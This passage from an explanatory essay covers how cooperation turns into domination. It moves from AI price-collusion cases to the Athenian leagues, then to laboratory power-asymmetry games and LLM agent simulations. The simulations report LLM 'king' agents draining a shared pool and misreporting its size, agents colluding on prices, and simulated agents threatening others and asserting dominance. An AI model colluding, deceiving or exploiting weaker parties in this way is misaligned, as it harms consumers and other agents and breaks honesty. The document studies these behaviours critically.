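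Some American states have gone further. California passed a law in 2025 that helps plaintiffs who allege collusion without direct evidence of a conspiracy. In June 2026, Californian consumers filed a proposed class action, a type of case that lets lawyers represent many people with small losses. It accuses petrol station operators, including Walmart and BP, of using an AI tool to inflate prices, according to PYMNTS's *California Consumers Sue Gas Stations Over AI Price Fixing* (2026). New York restricted algorithmic rent-setting, but a federal court has blocked part of its law on constitutional grounds, as PYMNTS's *Court Ruling Adds Constitutional Wrinkle to Algorithmic Pricing Debate* (2026) reports.

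Companies may not know what their own software is doing. Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude, and it replied that it would not. Daniel Glad, a Justice Department official, warned companies in May 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* proposes requiring companies to show how their agents behave in realistic tests before using them in markets, which would avoid the need to prove intent. But testing the model alone would not be enough, since the experiments by Bichler and colleagues suggest that an agent that passes with one set of market data might raise prices with another.

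### The risks of making AI better at cooperating

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) proposes a field of research on helping people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare, but warns that skill at cooperating can harm anyone left out. Sellers can collude on prices, criminals can use reputation systems to trade with one another, and bidders can rig an auction.

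The same skills can also help with coercion. Someone who understands what another person needs can make a better offer or a more effective threat. An agent that can bind itself to a promise can also bind itself to punish anyone who refuses its demands. Cooperation itself often depends on punishment, as when fear of a price war keeps the mills from cheating. It may therefore be hard to train agents to cooperate without also making them better at coercion.

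Dafoe and colleagues nevertheless think that large and widely shared improvements in cooperative skill would probably do more good than harm. They argue first that cooperation benefits its participants directly, while the harm to outsiders is indirect and will often be smaller. In the flour market, however, the harm is larger than the benefit, since buyers lose 150 and the mills gain 90. Much therefore depends on who learns to cooperate. The ten firms can already organise, so tools that made organising easier might do more for the ten million people. Tools that helped the mills monitor each other's prices would instead benefit the mills at the buyers' expense.

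Their second argument is that gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out, as when two chess players both train harder. They add that deterrence can limit the use of destructive abilities, and cite the restraint of nuclear powers towards one another. These points are reassuring only if rivals improve at about the same rate and deterrence never fails badly. They also suggest looking for skills that help with cooperation more than coercion. Contracts that bind every party may carry less risk of coercion than devices that let one party commit itself alone.

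Finally, they argue that larger cooperative groups have historically seemed to do better than smaller parasitic ones, from single cells to organisms and from tribes to states. The pattern is real, but many large states grew by conquest, and people who joined a larger group did not always keep a say in how it was run.

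## How did a voluntary Greek alliance become an empire?

The Delian League became an Athenian empire, but it began at its members' request. In 480 and 479 BC, an alliance of Greek cities under Spartan command defeated a Persian invasion. Many cities on the Aegean islands and the coast of what is now Turkey had until then been Persian subjects, and they wanted to keep fighting so that Persia could not return. They hated the Spartan commander, Pausanias, and asked Athens, which had the largest fleet in Greece, to lead them instead. Thucydides, in *History of the Peloponnesian War*, says they did so voluntarily. The Spartans wanted out of the war and did not object.

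Historians date the new alliance to 478/477, written this way because the Athenian year ran from midsummer to midsummer. Its members kept their treasury on the island of Delos and met there in a common congress. The Athenians decided which cities would supply warships and which would pay tribute in money.

Joining made sense for most members individually. A trireme, the standard warship, carried 200 men who each earned a drachma a day, so its crew cost 6,000 drachmas, or one talent of silver, a month. Pritchard (2018) points out in *Public Finance and War in Ancient Greece* that no single city could afford the long naval campaigns the war required. Most cities paid the league the same amount they had paid Persia, and in return they got a navy that kept Persia away.

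Thucydides puts the first assessment at 460 talents, but later records of payments suggest that only 200 to 250 talents came in as cash. Blackman (1969), in *The Athenian Navy and Allied Naval Contributions in the Pentecontaetia*, thinks the 460 also included the value of the allies' ships, at about a talent each. If the allies supplied 200 ships, his upper limit, about 260 talents would remain as cash, which roughly fits the later records. Other scholars think Thucydides got the figure wrong.

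### Money instead of ships

Over the next three decades, most of the cities that had supplied ships switched to paying money. Thucydides says they did so because they disliked being away from home on campaign, and he blames them for the result. Athens used the money to enlarge its own navy, and when the cities later revolted, they had neither the resources nor the experience to fight.

This could quickly change the balance of power. Suppose the allies start with 200 ships and Athens with 150, which are close to Blackman's guesses for the early league. Each time an ally withdraws a ship, Athens uses the ally's money to build one of its own. After 25 replacements, both sides have 175 ships. After 100, Athens has 250 and the allies have 100. The league has 350 ships throughout, so it is as strong against Persia as it was at the start, but the allies can no longer outfight Athens.

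A city with three ships could hardly affect this balance, and paying instead spared it the trouble of manning them. Blackman suggests that aging ships were another reason for the switch. Many of the allies' ships dated from around 480, and a trireme rarely lasted much more than 20 years. In the 460s and 450s, many cities therefore faced the cost of replacing a whole fleet at once, and a predictable annual payment may have looked cheaper.

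Plutarch's *Life of Cimon* gives the Athenian general Cimon a leading part in turning the alliance into an empire. Other generals punished cities that failed to send men and ships, but Cimon willingly accepted money or empty ships instead. He then used the allies' money to keep Athenians in constant training, which made them "lords of their own paymasters". Plutarch was writing more than 500 years later, and Blackman suspects him of exaggerating Cimon's role, because Plutarch credits the naval training to Pericles in another biography. However, Thucydides also describes the basic exchange.

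It is less clear whether the Athenians aimed at an empire from the start. Osborne observes in *The Athenian Empire* that they were new to international power and had not agreed on how to use it. Some may have wanted only to protect the other Greeks, while others saw an opportunity for Athens. The switch to money would have had the same effect whatever they intended.

### Leaving one at a time

Naxos was the first member to try to leave the league. Athens besieged the island and forced it back in. Thucydides gives no precise date for the revolt, and modern estimates range from about 471 to the mid-460s. The Persian threat was shrinking at the time. Soon after the revolt, in Thucydides' order of events, Cimon destroyed a Persian fleet of 200 ships at the river Eurymedon.

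Thasos, a rich island in the northern Aegean, revolted in about 465 after a quarrel with Athens over markets and a mine on the mainland opposite. It still had a navy but lost a sea battle in which, according to Plutarch, Cimon captured 33 of its ships. The Thasians then appealed to Sparta, which secretly promised to invade Athenian territory. An earthquake and a revolt by Sparta's subject population prevented the invasion. Thasos surrendered in the third year of an Athenian siege. It had to pull down its walls, hand over its ships and the mine, and pay tribute from then on.

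In 428 BC, envoys from Mytilene, the largest city on the island of Lesbos, told the Spartans why the allies had not resisted Athens together. In Thucydides' version of the speech, they say that too many cities had votes for the allies to unite. They say Athens had also led the stronger allies against the weaker ones first, so the strong had nobody left to help them when Athens turned on them. The last stallholder was in a similar position once the others had signed. The envoys add that an alliance is secure only when each side is equally afraid of the other, which is close to the reasoning that protected Cleo.

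The Mytileneans wanted Sparta's help with a revolt, so they had a reason to make Athens look calculating. Osborne adds that the speeches in Thucydides partly contain arguments Thucydides thought the speakers should have used. But the order of events supports the Mytileneans' account. By about 450, only Lesbos, Chios and Samos still supplied ships regularly. Samos lost its fleet after a revolt in 440–439, and Mytilene lost its fleet in 427. After that, only Chios and one smaller city on Lesbos still supplied ships.

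### Moving the treasury and tightening control

In 454, the league's treasury moved from Delos to Athens. Thucydides does not mention the move, and historians infer the date from Athenian inscriptions. These begin in 454/453 and list the sixtieth of each city's tribute that went to the goddess Athena. Persia had just defeated a large Athenian expedition to Egypt, so safety was at least a plausible reason for moving the money.

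Samos seems to have made the proposal. Discentes' *The Allied Perspective on Athenian Imperialism* (2023) suggests that the Samians supported it because they contributed ships and had no money in the treasury. If so, a member with little to lose helped remove one of the other members' few checks on Athens. The evidence for the Samian proposal is problematic because Plutarch has the Athenian statesman Aristides comment on it, and Aristides was long dead by 454. Blackman thinks the Samians may have made a similar, unsuccessful proposal earlier.

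Large-scale fighting with Persia ended in about 449, although historians disagree about whether there was a formal peace treaty. The league had lost its original purpose, but Athens went on collecting tribute. In *Ancient Ionia under the Athenian Empire, 454-412 BCE*, Nudell describes Athenian control as growing as the conflict with Persia wound down. Athens alone now decided how much to collect and how to spend it. It put garrisons and governors in some cities, settled its own citizens on some members' land and moved important trials to Athenian courts. In 425, during its long war with Sparta, it tripled the tribute to 1,200 talents. According to Plutarch, even some Athenians objected to spending the allies' money on temples such as the Parthenon. Any tribute spent this way was a clear case of capture, though scholars still dispute how much of the cost it covered.

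The dates of many of these controls are uncertain. Scholars used to date an inscription before about 445 if the mason had carved the letter sigma with three strokes instead of four. Osborne reports that laser photography of one worn stone with a three-stroke sigma points to a date of 418/417, almost 30 years after that cutoff. If some of the harshest decrees belong to the 420s, Athens may have imposed them under the pressure of war with Sparta. Earlier dates would make them look more like the deliberate policy of a city at peace. Athens had subjugated Naxos and Thasos before either date.

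### Did the members gain anything?

Whether a city gained from the alliance depends on what would have happened to it without Athens. For many cities on the Asian coast, the alternative was probably Persian rule with a similar tax. In 412 Sparta, needing money to defeat Athens, agreed to let Persia tax these cities again, and in 386 they returned fully to Persian rule. These cities may well have been better off under Athens, even after it began to dominate them. An island such as Thasos, which was farther from Persia and had a mine to lose, benefited less.

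Merchants probably gained from safer seas, and poor men from allied cities could earn wages as rowers in the Athenian fleet. Geoffrey de Ste. Croix argued in 1954 that poorer citizens in many allied cities preferred Athens to their own oligarchs. *Athens and Its Allies* (Stein, 2023) also rejects the view that everybody hated the empire. The evidence is mixed. Many members revolted within two years of Athens's disastrous defeat in Sicily in 413, which suggests that fear had kept them in the alliance. But the democrats of Samos stayed loyal until after Athens surrendered in 404.

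Some recent scholars also question whether control ran in only one direction. Leah Lazar, in *Athenian Power in the Fifth Century BC* (2024), treats Athenian power as flexible and partly negotiated with the allies. Morris (2005) thinks Athens is better understood as building a state than as ruling an empire. Both may be right about how Athens governed, but members still could not leave the alliance.

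### A second league, with promises in writing

A century after the first league, Athens needed allies again, this time against Sparta. Many cities remembered the empire, so Athens had to persuade them that it would not build another. In early 377 (378/377 in the Athenian calendar), the Athenian assembly passed a decree inviting other states to join what historians call the Second Athenian League.

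Attic Inscriptions Online's *Decree inviting states to join the Second Athenian League, 378/7 BC* gives the terms of membership. Each member would remain free and autonomous under whatever constitution it chose, with no garrison, governor or tribute. Athens would give up any property it held in members' territory, and no Athenian could buy a house or land there or accept it as security for a loan. Any ally could report a breach to the allies' representatives, who would sell the property and give the informer half the proceeds. Anyone who proposed to annul these terms faced trial by the Athenians and the allies, with death or exile as the penalty.

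The allies had their own council, separate from the Athenian assembly, with one vote for each city. By 373, Athens was asking members for money, which it called "contributions" to avoid the word "tribute". The difference was real because, as Pritchard explains, the council approved both the amounts and how Athens could spend them. The contributions came to around 60 talents a year in the 340s, after several important members had left.

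Athens kept most of its promises for most of the league's life. It did not bring back the old tribute, and there is little sign of Athenians buying up members' land. But after a revolt on the island of Ceos in the 360s, it required some of the islanders' lawsuits to go to Athens on appeal. By 356, it also had a garrison on Andros, another member. Athenian generals were often short of money to pay their crews, so they extorted it from neutral cities and from seagoing merchants, who were paying largely for protection from the Athenians themselves.

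Athens also captured Samos in 365 and settled its own citizens there. Samos did not belong to the league, so this did not break the decree, but the settlers could easily have reminded members of the old empire. Historians disagree about how much such episodes mattered. Jack Cargill argued in 1981 that the league remained a free alliance, and he attributed its losses mainly to Thebes, a former member that encouraged others to leave. Hamilton (1980) argues in *Isocrates, IG ii2 43, Greek Propaganda and Imperialism* that the alliance soon led to a revival of Athenian imperialism.

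In 357, Chios, Rhodes, Cos and Byzantium went to war to leave the league, in a conflict known as the Social War, from the Latin word for allies. They needed Athens less because Thebes had broken Spartan power at the battle of Leuctra in 371, and they had the support of Mausolus, who ruled nearby Caria for the Persian king. The ancient historian Diodorus says they had 100 ships and Athens had 120. After two years of defeats and a threat of Persian intervention, Athens let them go in 355. A smaller league survived until Philip II of Macedon defeated Athens in 338. Leaving a league led by one powerful partner did not secure autonomy for Rhodes and Cos, which soon came under the control of Mausolus.

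### Written guarantees and warships

| | Delian League | Second Athenian League |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the payments | Athens | The allies' council |
| Size of the payments | 460 talents at first, perhaps including ships; 1,200 in 425 | About 60 talents a year in the 340s |
| Promises about garrisons and land | None known | Detailed, with penalties |
| Major attempts to leave | Athens crushed Naxos, Thasos, Samos and Mytilene | Four members left after a war |

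Members of both leagues paid a city with a stronger navy, so paying for protection does not always end in empire. Control over the money made a large difference. In the first league, Athens could spend the allies' payments on ships and use the ships to collect more. In the second, the payments were small and the council had a say in how Athens spent them. Athens spent about 500 talents a year on its forces in the 370s and 360s, much of it from its own taxes and from plunder.

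In both leagues, a member's ability to leave depended heavily on whether others would fight beside it, even if it had a navy. Thasos had a navy but lost when it fought alone, while the four rebels of 357 combined their ships and had outside help.

The effect of the written guarantees is less certain. They gave the allies a clear standard for judging Athens and probably discouraged individual Athenians from buying land abroad. But no court could overrule the Athenian assembly, so the commitment problem remained, and the rebels finally left by force. The guarantees may also have resulted from Athens's weakness as much as they caused its restraint. Athens offered them when it was poorer and needed allies, after the peace of 386 had given Persia and Sparta a pretext to attack any city that subjugated others.

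Two cases are too few to separate these influences or to establish how often such alliances become empires. A proper test of the guarantees would require a league whose leader was as strong as Athens was in 450 but had made the promises of 377.

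## What happens in experiments when one cooperator has more power?

The two Greek leagues differed in so many ways that nobody can say how much unequal power alone mattered. In a laboratory, researchers can change one member's power and keep the rest of the situation the same. *Bosses and Kings* (Cox, Ostrom and Walker, 2011) did this with 280 students in 70 groups of four.

### A boss and a king

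In one version of their game, each group began with a common pool of $120. A member could take up to $30 from it in steps of $3, but every $3 taken was worth only $1 to the person who took it. The group then divided whatever remained equally. A member who took z dollars therefore earned

z/3 + (what remained in the pool)/4

A member who takes another $3 from the pool gains $1 and loses 75 cents as his share of the smaller pool, so he comes out 25 cents ahead. Each of the other three loses 75 cents. A selfish member therefore does best by taking the full $30, whatever the others do. But each member earns only $10 if everyone does this, compared with $30 if nobody takes anything.

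In groups with equal power, all four members chose at the same time. In the other groups, three members chose first, and the fourth saw their choices before choosing. This last mover was either a "boss", who had the same $30 limit as everyone else, or a "king", who had no limit and could take everything that was left. Each group played only once, and nobody knew who else was in their group, so the last mover had no reputation to protect.

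In the second version, each person started with $10 of private money and could give some or all of it to a group fund, which tripled the gifts and divided the total equally. A king could take what the others had given. Giving $10 had the same effect on everyone's earnings as leaving $30 in the common pool, so people who cared only about the final sums would behave the same way in both versions.

In both versions, groups with equal power earned well over the $40 that four selfish members would have made. Groups with a boss earned less on average, but in the common pool version the difference could be due to chance. Kings reduced earnings much more than bosses did. The table gives the average dollar amounts in the shared fund or pool for three of the conditions. The last column follows from the payoff rule.

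| Condition | Each first mover gave or left (out of $30) | Last mover | Group's earnings (from $40 to $120) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boss, private money | $16.44 | Gave $10.62 | About $80 |
| King, private money | $15.84 | Took $0.63 | About $71 |
| King, common pool | $13.41 | Took $30 and another $18.16 | About $55 |

In the common pool version, the first three members left about $70 and the king took $48. This earned him only about $4 more than taking nothing, and it cost each of the others about $12. The average king finished with about $22 and his subjects with $11 each. The subjects could have been sure of $10 by taking their full $30 at the start, so they gained almost nothing by leaving money in the pool. Many seem to have expected this, since first movers left significantly less when there was a king than when everyone had equal power.

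Kings took much more from the common pool than from the private gifts, although the first movers had behaved much the same in both versions. Cox and colleagues explain this by reciprocity. They suggest that kings respond differently to three people who have given up their own money than to three who have already taken some from the pool. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin, because once the researchers allowed for the differences between conditions, the amount that first movers had given or left did not reliably predict what the last mover did.

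Unequal power still made groups less efficient when play was repeated, although people might treat one another better if they had to meet again. In *Power Asymmetry in Repeated Play of Provision and Appropriation Games*, Cox, Sadiraj and Walker (2024) gave one member both better information and the ability to take what others had provided or left. The loss of efficiency was again larger when members took from a shared resource than when they contributed to one. First movers earned less than the last mover only in the taking version. *Power asymmetry destabilizes reciprocal cooperation in social dilemmas* likewise finds, in an evolutionary model, that cooperation between individuals who meet repeatedly declines as their power becomes more unequal.

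### When a language model is king

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) adapts the common pool game for LLM agents in a simulation called SovSim. Its predecessor, GovSim (2024), gave groups of LLM agents a shared resource and equal powers. Borah reports that only a small fraction of the models in GovSim sustained the resource, mostly because the others failed to reason about the long-term effects of what they took.

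In SovSim, four agents running on the same model play for up to 12 rounds. The pool starts at $120, and the payoff rule from the human experiment applies in every round. Whatever remains after each round doubles, up to $120, so the group can take $60 every round without shrinking the pool. If less than $12 remains, the pool is lost for the rest of the game. The boss and the king have the same powers as before. Borah also added another type of king, who alone sees the true size of the pool and tells the other three a figure that may be false.

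When the pool can regrow, even a completely selfish king should let it recover. Suppose the other three always take $12 each, leaving $84. A king who takes all of it in the first round earns $28, and the game ends. If he takes only $24, he earns $23 in that round and the pool recovers fully. He can do this 11 times and then take the whole $84 in the last round, earning $281 in total.

Most of the kings did not. Borah ran eleven models five times in each setting.

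| Setting | Runs that lasted all 12 rounds (out of 55) | Average change in a model's survival rate |
|---|---|---|
| Equal power | 52 | – |
| Boss | 36 | −34.5% |
| King | 15 | −72.7% |
| King who may misreport | 7 | −87.3% |

Limiting what the most powerful agent could take made a large difference. GPT-5's groups lasted all 12 rounds in every run with a boss, but fewer than four rounds on average with a king. A resource can last even when it is shared unequally, however. The GPT-5 boss took about $30 a round while each worker took about $9, so in a typical round the boss earned about $26 and each worker about $19. The group could have kept this up indefinitely, because the workers took so little that the boss's $30 did no lasting damage.

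Some kings showed restraint. The pool survived every run in which GPT-4o or Gemini-3.1-Flash was king, three of five runs with DeepSeek-V3.2 and two of five with o3. Gemini's case is unusual because the king in effect made up for the peasants. The peasants took more than an equal share of the sustainable amount in every round, while the king did so in only one of 12. Like Ana at the canal gates, all these kings still had the power to ruin the others.

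GPT-4o also stopped holding back once restraint no longer benefited it. As king, it took roughly $15 to $20 a round for 11 rounds and then about $75 in the last, when it wrote that sustainability no longer mattered because the pool would not regrow. A selfish king who looked ahead would have behaved in much the same way, so the first 11 rounds are evidence of foresight but not of concern for the peasants.

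### Kings who may lie

Kings who could misreport the size of the pool did so in 108 of 115 rounds across the six models that Borah examined in detail, and most of the models tended to understate it. However, the kings had been told that the figure did not have to be true, which comes close to suggesting a lie. The high rate is therefore poor evidence of how often such agents would deceive others unprompted.

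The effect of the lies is also less clear than it appears from the table. The number of surviving runs fell from 15 to 7, but across those six models the pool lasted only 0.7 rounds less on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The change in how payoffs were divided was clearer, as kings who could lie took a larger share of what was left and earnings became more unequal. A low announcement gives peasants a reason to take less, which leaves more for the king. It could even help preserve the pool if the king also held back.

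### Models that knew better

The kings emptied the pool even though the models could mostly do the sums. Borah tested six models with sets of 50 questions. GPT-4o-mini chose a sustainable amount every time in testing, but when it was king, the pool collapsed within a round or two. All six models scored between 92% and 96% when they had to choose between taking the maximum at once and following a sustainable plan that yielded more over several rounds. In its test, o4-mini spotted every false announcement, but its groups still collapsed in every run with a king who could lie.

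Peasants cannot save a pool from a king who takes everything, however well they reason. The kings' behavior is harder to explain because they ran on the same models that had passed the tests. The test questions set a greedy plan beside a patient one, and a model may not make that comparison when it only has to decide how much to take this round. Whatever the reason, a good score on such questions is a poor guide to how a model will use power.

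The word "king" might have encouraged the agents to act out a familiar story about greedy monarchs. Borah tested this on two models by replacing the titles with neutral labels such as "Agent D". The results barely changed. GPT-4o-mini still exhausted the pool almost at once, and GPT-4o still preserved it in all five runs.

Borah also concludes that GPT-4o's first-round choices came closest to those of the human kings, taking $17.40 against a human average of $18.16. This seems to misread the human experiment. The $18.16 is what human kings took beyond the first $30, so their full average was about $48. Borah also treats $13.41 as the total the human peasants left, but it is what each peasant left out of $30. No king could have taken $18.16 from a total of $13.41. On the corrected figures, GPT-4o took far less than the human kings, while Llama-3.3-70B, at $60, took somewhat more. Even this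 comparison is rough, because the people played only once and had no future harvest to protect.

### What the peasants could not do

The 55 runs per setting, five for each of eleven models, were not very independent. Borah set the models to choose their most likely output each time, and for several models all five runs in a setting ended in the same round. It is therefore safer to treat the results as evidence from eleven models than from 55 separate groups. The damage done by kings is large enough to be credible despite this limitation. In a statistical analysis of six models, having a king shortened the pool's life by about seven rounds out of 12. Differences between individual models are less certain, and developers have since released stronger models. Because the eleven models ranged from complete restraint to immediate ruin, they offer little basis for predicting how a new one would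 behave.

The rules also gave the peasants almost no way to resist the king. They could not talk to one another, punish him or form a coalition against him, and could only decide how much to take before he did. By contrast, a !Kung band can mock a boastful hunter, and the weak players in the Wuhan experiment could leave a strong partner out of their coalition. SovSim therefore measures what powerful agents do when nobody can resist them. Whether LLM agents could keep a king in check, as some human groups do, is a separate question, although the price collusion experiments showed that they can sustain cooperation among equals.

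### Agents that make their own groups

The researchers gave the kings in these experiments their power. Other simulations let agents with the same basic abilities interact freely, so researchers can see whether some come to rule the rest. In *TerraLingua* (2026), 20 LLM agents start on a grid where they have to find food to survive. They can message neighbours, give them energy, take it from them, or produce offspring. They can also leave written notes that other agents can read, change or destroy. Each agent lives for at most 100 steps, but its notes can last much longer, and a run can continue for 3,000 steps.

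Agents shared energy, divided up work and invited one another to join groups, and conflict was rare. The notes helped hold groups together. On average, 41% of a community's members read a given note, compared with 6% of outsiders. When agents could write notes but not read them, they formed more separate communities and became less generous.

A few agents tried to give orders. Late in one run, an agent posted a note on a signpost ordering everyone to report to a certain place and warning that "non-compliance will be met with decisive action." Over the next hundred steps, agents posted other notes declaring independence and calling such mandates outdated. Someone later posted a threat of destruction for any collaboration without permission. The sequence resembles a political struggle, but the notes don't show that anyone obeyed the orders or that refusing had consequences.

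Theft comes closer to dominance, because an agent that runs out of energy dies. In an early episode, one agent repeatedly took energy from another. The victim took some back and threatened further countermeasures, and the thief moved away to avoid conflict. This attempt at exploitation failed because the victim could retaliate. Elsewhere, agents defended territory by draining energy from those who entered it, and one announced that it was "continuing to assert dominance in the area." Unlike SovSim's peasants, who had nowhere to go, an agent could still leave such an area if it could find food outside it.

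Displays of dominance were most common when food was plentiful. The agents in that condition also had a longer memory than most, but the food was probably responsible, because another condition with the same memory and scarce food produced fewer displays. *TerraLingua* suggests that agents with less pressure to survive needed one another less and turned to defending territory. This is possible, but each condition had only five runs, and a language model labelled behaviour such as dominance. The researchers had also given most of the agents personality traits that included a tendency to dominate, partly to offset the cooperative habits that models acquire in training. The displays therefore do not show that LLM agents would seek dominance without those traits.

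### Stable groups and busy members

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, tested whether LLM agents form lasting groups. They ran 2,400 episodes with GPT-4, Claude-3 and Llama-3. Each agent belonged to one group at a time, and an arrangement counted as stable if no agent preferred to join another group or work alone. With ordinary instructions, 41.8% of the arrangements were stable. The figure rose to 58.4% when agents reasoned step by step, and to 73.2% when the instructions gave them a structured way to compare the possible groups.

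A stable arrangement is not necessarily a good one. Guo and colleagues point out that an agent which consistently prefers an inferior group still contributes to stability, because it would not switch groups. Stability and welfare did go together in one comparison, where a simple method that matched agents greedily produced less of both than more structured methods did. In the model, the only stable arrangement can also be one with no coalitions. In the researchers' worked example, the formula gives each of three agents about 0.3 if it works alone but only about 0.1 in a pair, because the formula penalises coordination so heavily, so the arrangement is stable only if all three work separately.

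The stability rates are weak evidence about dominance because the model leaves out most of what made coalitions dangerous for Cleo. Group members share the group's value equally, and nobody can expel a partner or take a larger share by force. An agent that dislikes its group can state a preference for another. Such a group might be stable because its terms suit everyone, whereas the groups of power-holders in the junta model were stable because everyone feared what would happen next.

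Unequal influence can also develop among agents with no power to coerce one another. In *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?*, Venkatesh and Cui (2026) analysed more than 1.5 million interactions in teams of 8 to 512 LLM agents working on coding, planning and reasoning tasks. Although all the agents in a team had the same model, instructions and tools, a few of them produced a disproportionate share of the reasoning, and this concentration increased with team size. Venkatesh and Cui attribute it to a process in which ideas that attract attention early go on to attract more.

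They call the most active agents "intellectual elites", but they identify them by the share of claims each agent contributes. An agent with a large share may be steering the team, or may just be doing most of the work. A large share also doesn't give it any way to punish agents that ignore it. Removing the busiest agents partway through a task would be more informative. If the others soon managed without them, the elite had influence but little power. If the work collapsed, those agents had been in a position like Ana's at the canal gates, and the next question would be whether they could use it to extract better terms.

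## What lets members of a coalition keep their autonomy?

Even a selfish king in SovSim had a reason to spare the pool, because it would grow back and he could harvest it again. A strong member of a coalition may respect a weaker one's share for the same reason. A short derivation gives the largest share this motive can protect.

### Derivation: how large a share is safe?

A strong party and a weak one together produce an output of 1 in every period, and they have agreed that the weak party gets a share w. The strong party can honour the agreement, or it can seize the whole output once. After a seizure the weak party never works with it again, and the strong party produces θ per period alone. Its discount factor, δ, is the value it places on income in the next period relative to the same income now. (Mohseni's bargaining model uses this letter for something else.)

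A steady income of x per period is worth x/(1 − δ). Honouring the agreement is therefore worth (1 − w)/(1 − δ) to the strong party, and seizing is worth 1 + δθ/(1 − δ). Honouring is at least as good if

w ≤ δ(1 − θ)

Suppose δ is 0.9. A strong party that would produce half as much alone (θ = 0.5) will honour any share up to 0.45. If it would produce 95% as much alone (θ = 0.95), the limit falls to 0.045. The limit also falls when the strong party is less patient. If θ is 0.5 but the party values the next period half as much as this one (δ = 0.5), it will honour a share of at most 0.25.

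The formula gives only the largest share that would be safe, so the weak party may get less. It also assumes that losing the partnership is the only punishment for seizing. If outsiders also boycotted the strong party, and it lost 0.2 per period as a result, the limit would rise from 0.045 to 0.225. But if the strong party could force the weak one to keep working, it would lose nothing by seizing, and no share would be safe.

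Irrigation in Nepal fits the formula well. Farmers at the head of a canal can take water before it reaches the tail, but they need the tail-enders' labour to repair the simple dams that feed it. In *Coping with Asymmetries in the Commons* (1993), Elinor Ostrom and Roy Gardner found a wider gap in water supply between head and tail where canals had permanent headworks, which need less repair. Such canals may differ in other ways, but the permanent headworks seem to have reduced the tail-enders' bargaining power.

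### When the balance of power is shifting

The derivation treats θ as fixed, but if the strong party will need its partner less next year, its promises are less credible now. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) showed that such a shift can cause a war even when both sides know everything about each other and would prefer a peaceful deal.

Suppose two villages share a valley that yields 100 sacks a year. If they fight, the winner takes the valley for good, but the fighting permanently ruins a fifth of the land. The upper village would have a 70% chance of winning this year, but the lower village is growing and would have a 70% chance from next year on.

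| | Upper village | Lower village |
|---|---|---|
| Expected sacks a year from fighting now | 56 | 24 |
| Expected sacks a year from fighting later | 24 | 56 |
| A permanent split that both prefer to fighting now | 60 | 40 |

From next year, the lower village can expect 56 sacks a year from fighting, so it will no longer settle for 40. The upper village can then count on at most 44 a year. With a discount factor of 0.9, fighting now is worth 560 sacks to the upper village, while waiting is worth at most 496, even if the lower village hands over this year's whole harvest. The upper village therefore attacks, and both lose the 60–40 split. Fearon points out that a declining party in this position fears the peace it will have to accept later, and need not fear an attack.

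Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found the same mechanism in several kinds of conflict. Bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the surplus that peace would preserve. Gradual shifts are therefore less likely to cause a fight, but a member can still lose its autonomy through them. Powell describes a later model of Fearon's in which two states bargain over land that itself adds to military strength. If each small concession changes the odds of winning only slightly, the states never fight. Instead, one side makes a series of demands, each of which leaves the other indifferent between fighting and giving in, so the other never gains by resisting. Athens's allies gave up their ships in similarly small steps.

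Patience protects the weak party in the derivation, but here it makes conflict more likely, because a patient party cares more about the bad terms to come. Tingley tested this with 72 students in *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011). One player proposed a division of a prize, and the other could reject it and trigger a costly lottery for the whole prize. The proposer's chance of winning the lottery rose from 30% in the first period to 70% afterwards. Once the students had some experience, they rejected 63% of first offers when the game was likely to continue and 51% when it was likely to end soon. That difference could be due to chance, though it was clearer among offers of at least half the prize. The theory also predicted no rejections when the game was likely to end soon, so something other than the commitment problem caused many of them. Proposers in those games offered less than the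 theory predicted, which may partly explain the rejections.

Other experiments support the mechanism more firmly. *Rationalist Experiments on War* (Quek, 2015) found that the commitment problem sharply increased conflict. In experiments by Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022), high fighting costs almost eliminated such wars if the rising side made a large enough offer at the start. A rising party can therefore sometimes win trust by making concessions early. Fearon suggests that it might also give away some of the sources of its new strength. European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains, which reduced the rivals' reasons to attack.

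### Leaving at a tolerable cost

A member who can leave without losing much has less need to trust anyone's promises. She can also get better terms if she stays, as Mara could if the miller made her a good enough offer.

During the Cold War, the Warsaw Pact and NATO each had one member far stronger than the rest, but weaker members faced very different consequences for withdrawing. In 1956 Hungary's government announced that it was leaving the Warsaw Pact, and Soviet troops overthrew it within days. Ten years later France left NATO's military command and told foreign troops to leave, and the American troops did. Withdrawing was easier for France because it remained a member of NATO and its neighbours still lay between it and the Soviet army.

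Letting members leave easily can also destroy useful cooperation. Suppose three farms each gain 30 a year from a canal that costs 60 a year to maintain. They pay 20 each and come out 10 ahead. One of them finds a well that would leave it 11 ahead, so it drops out. The other two would now have to pay 30 each, which is all they gain from the canal. The farm that left gains 1 and the others lose 20 between them. The other two could have kept it in by cutting its payment to 18 and paying 21 each. But then a farm without a well might threaten to leave too, to get a similar discount.

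Fearon argues in *Separatist Wars, Partition, and World Order* that partitions can't be judged one at a time, because if a certain amount of violence wins one group its own state, other groups have a reason to be violent too. According to *A Dynamic Theory of Secession*, the group in power can always keep the peace with a small enough minority by offering it an acceptable share. Conflict and secession become possible when a minority's contribution to the country's surplus is out of proportion to its size.

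### Bargaining as a group

A coalition may lose little when a single member leaves. *The Case of the Merchant Guild* (Greif, Milgrom and Weingast, 1994) applies this point to medieval trade. A ruler who robbed one foreign merchant lost little if only the victim stayed away, because others would take his place. A guild could threaten the ruler with the loss of everyone's trade. In 1358 the Hansa, an association of German trading towns, stopped trading with Flanders over the treatment of its merchants in Bruges. Two years later the merchants recovered their privileges and gained new ones.

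Embargoes are hard to maintain because they raise prices in the town under embargo, so merchants who keep trading there earn more. The Hansa threatened to expel towns that broke an embargo. Merchants who wanted their guild to restrain a ruler thus had to give the guild some power over themselves. A guild strong enough to keep its members out of Bruges could also exclude competitors from a market. The historian Sheilagh Ogilvie argued in 2011 that merchant guilds mainly enriched their members at other people's expense.

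People can cooperate to some extent with much less organisation. In *Beyond Markets and States*, Ostrom (2009) reports that once participants in shared-resource experiments could talk, they took less from the resource and earned more as a group, even though nothing they said was binding.

### Spreading the means of force

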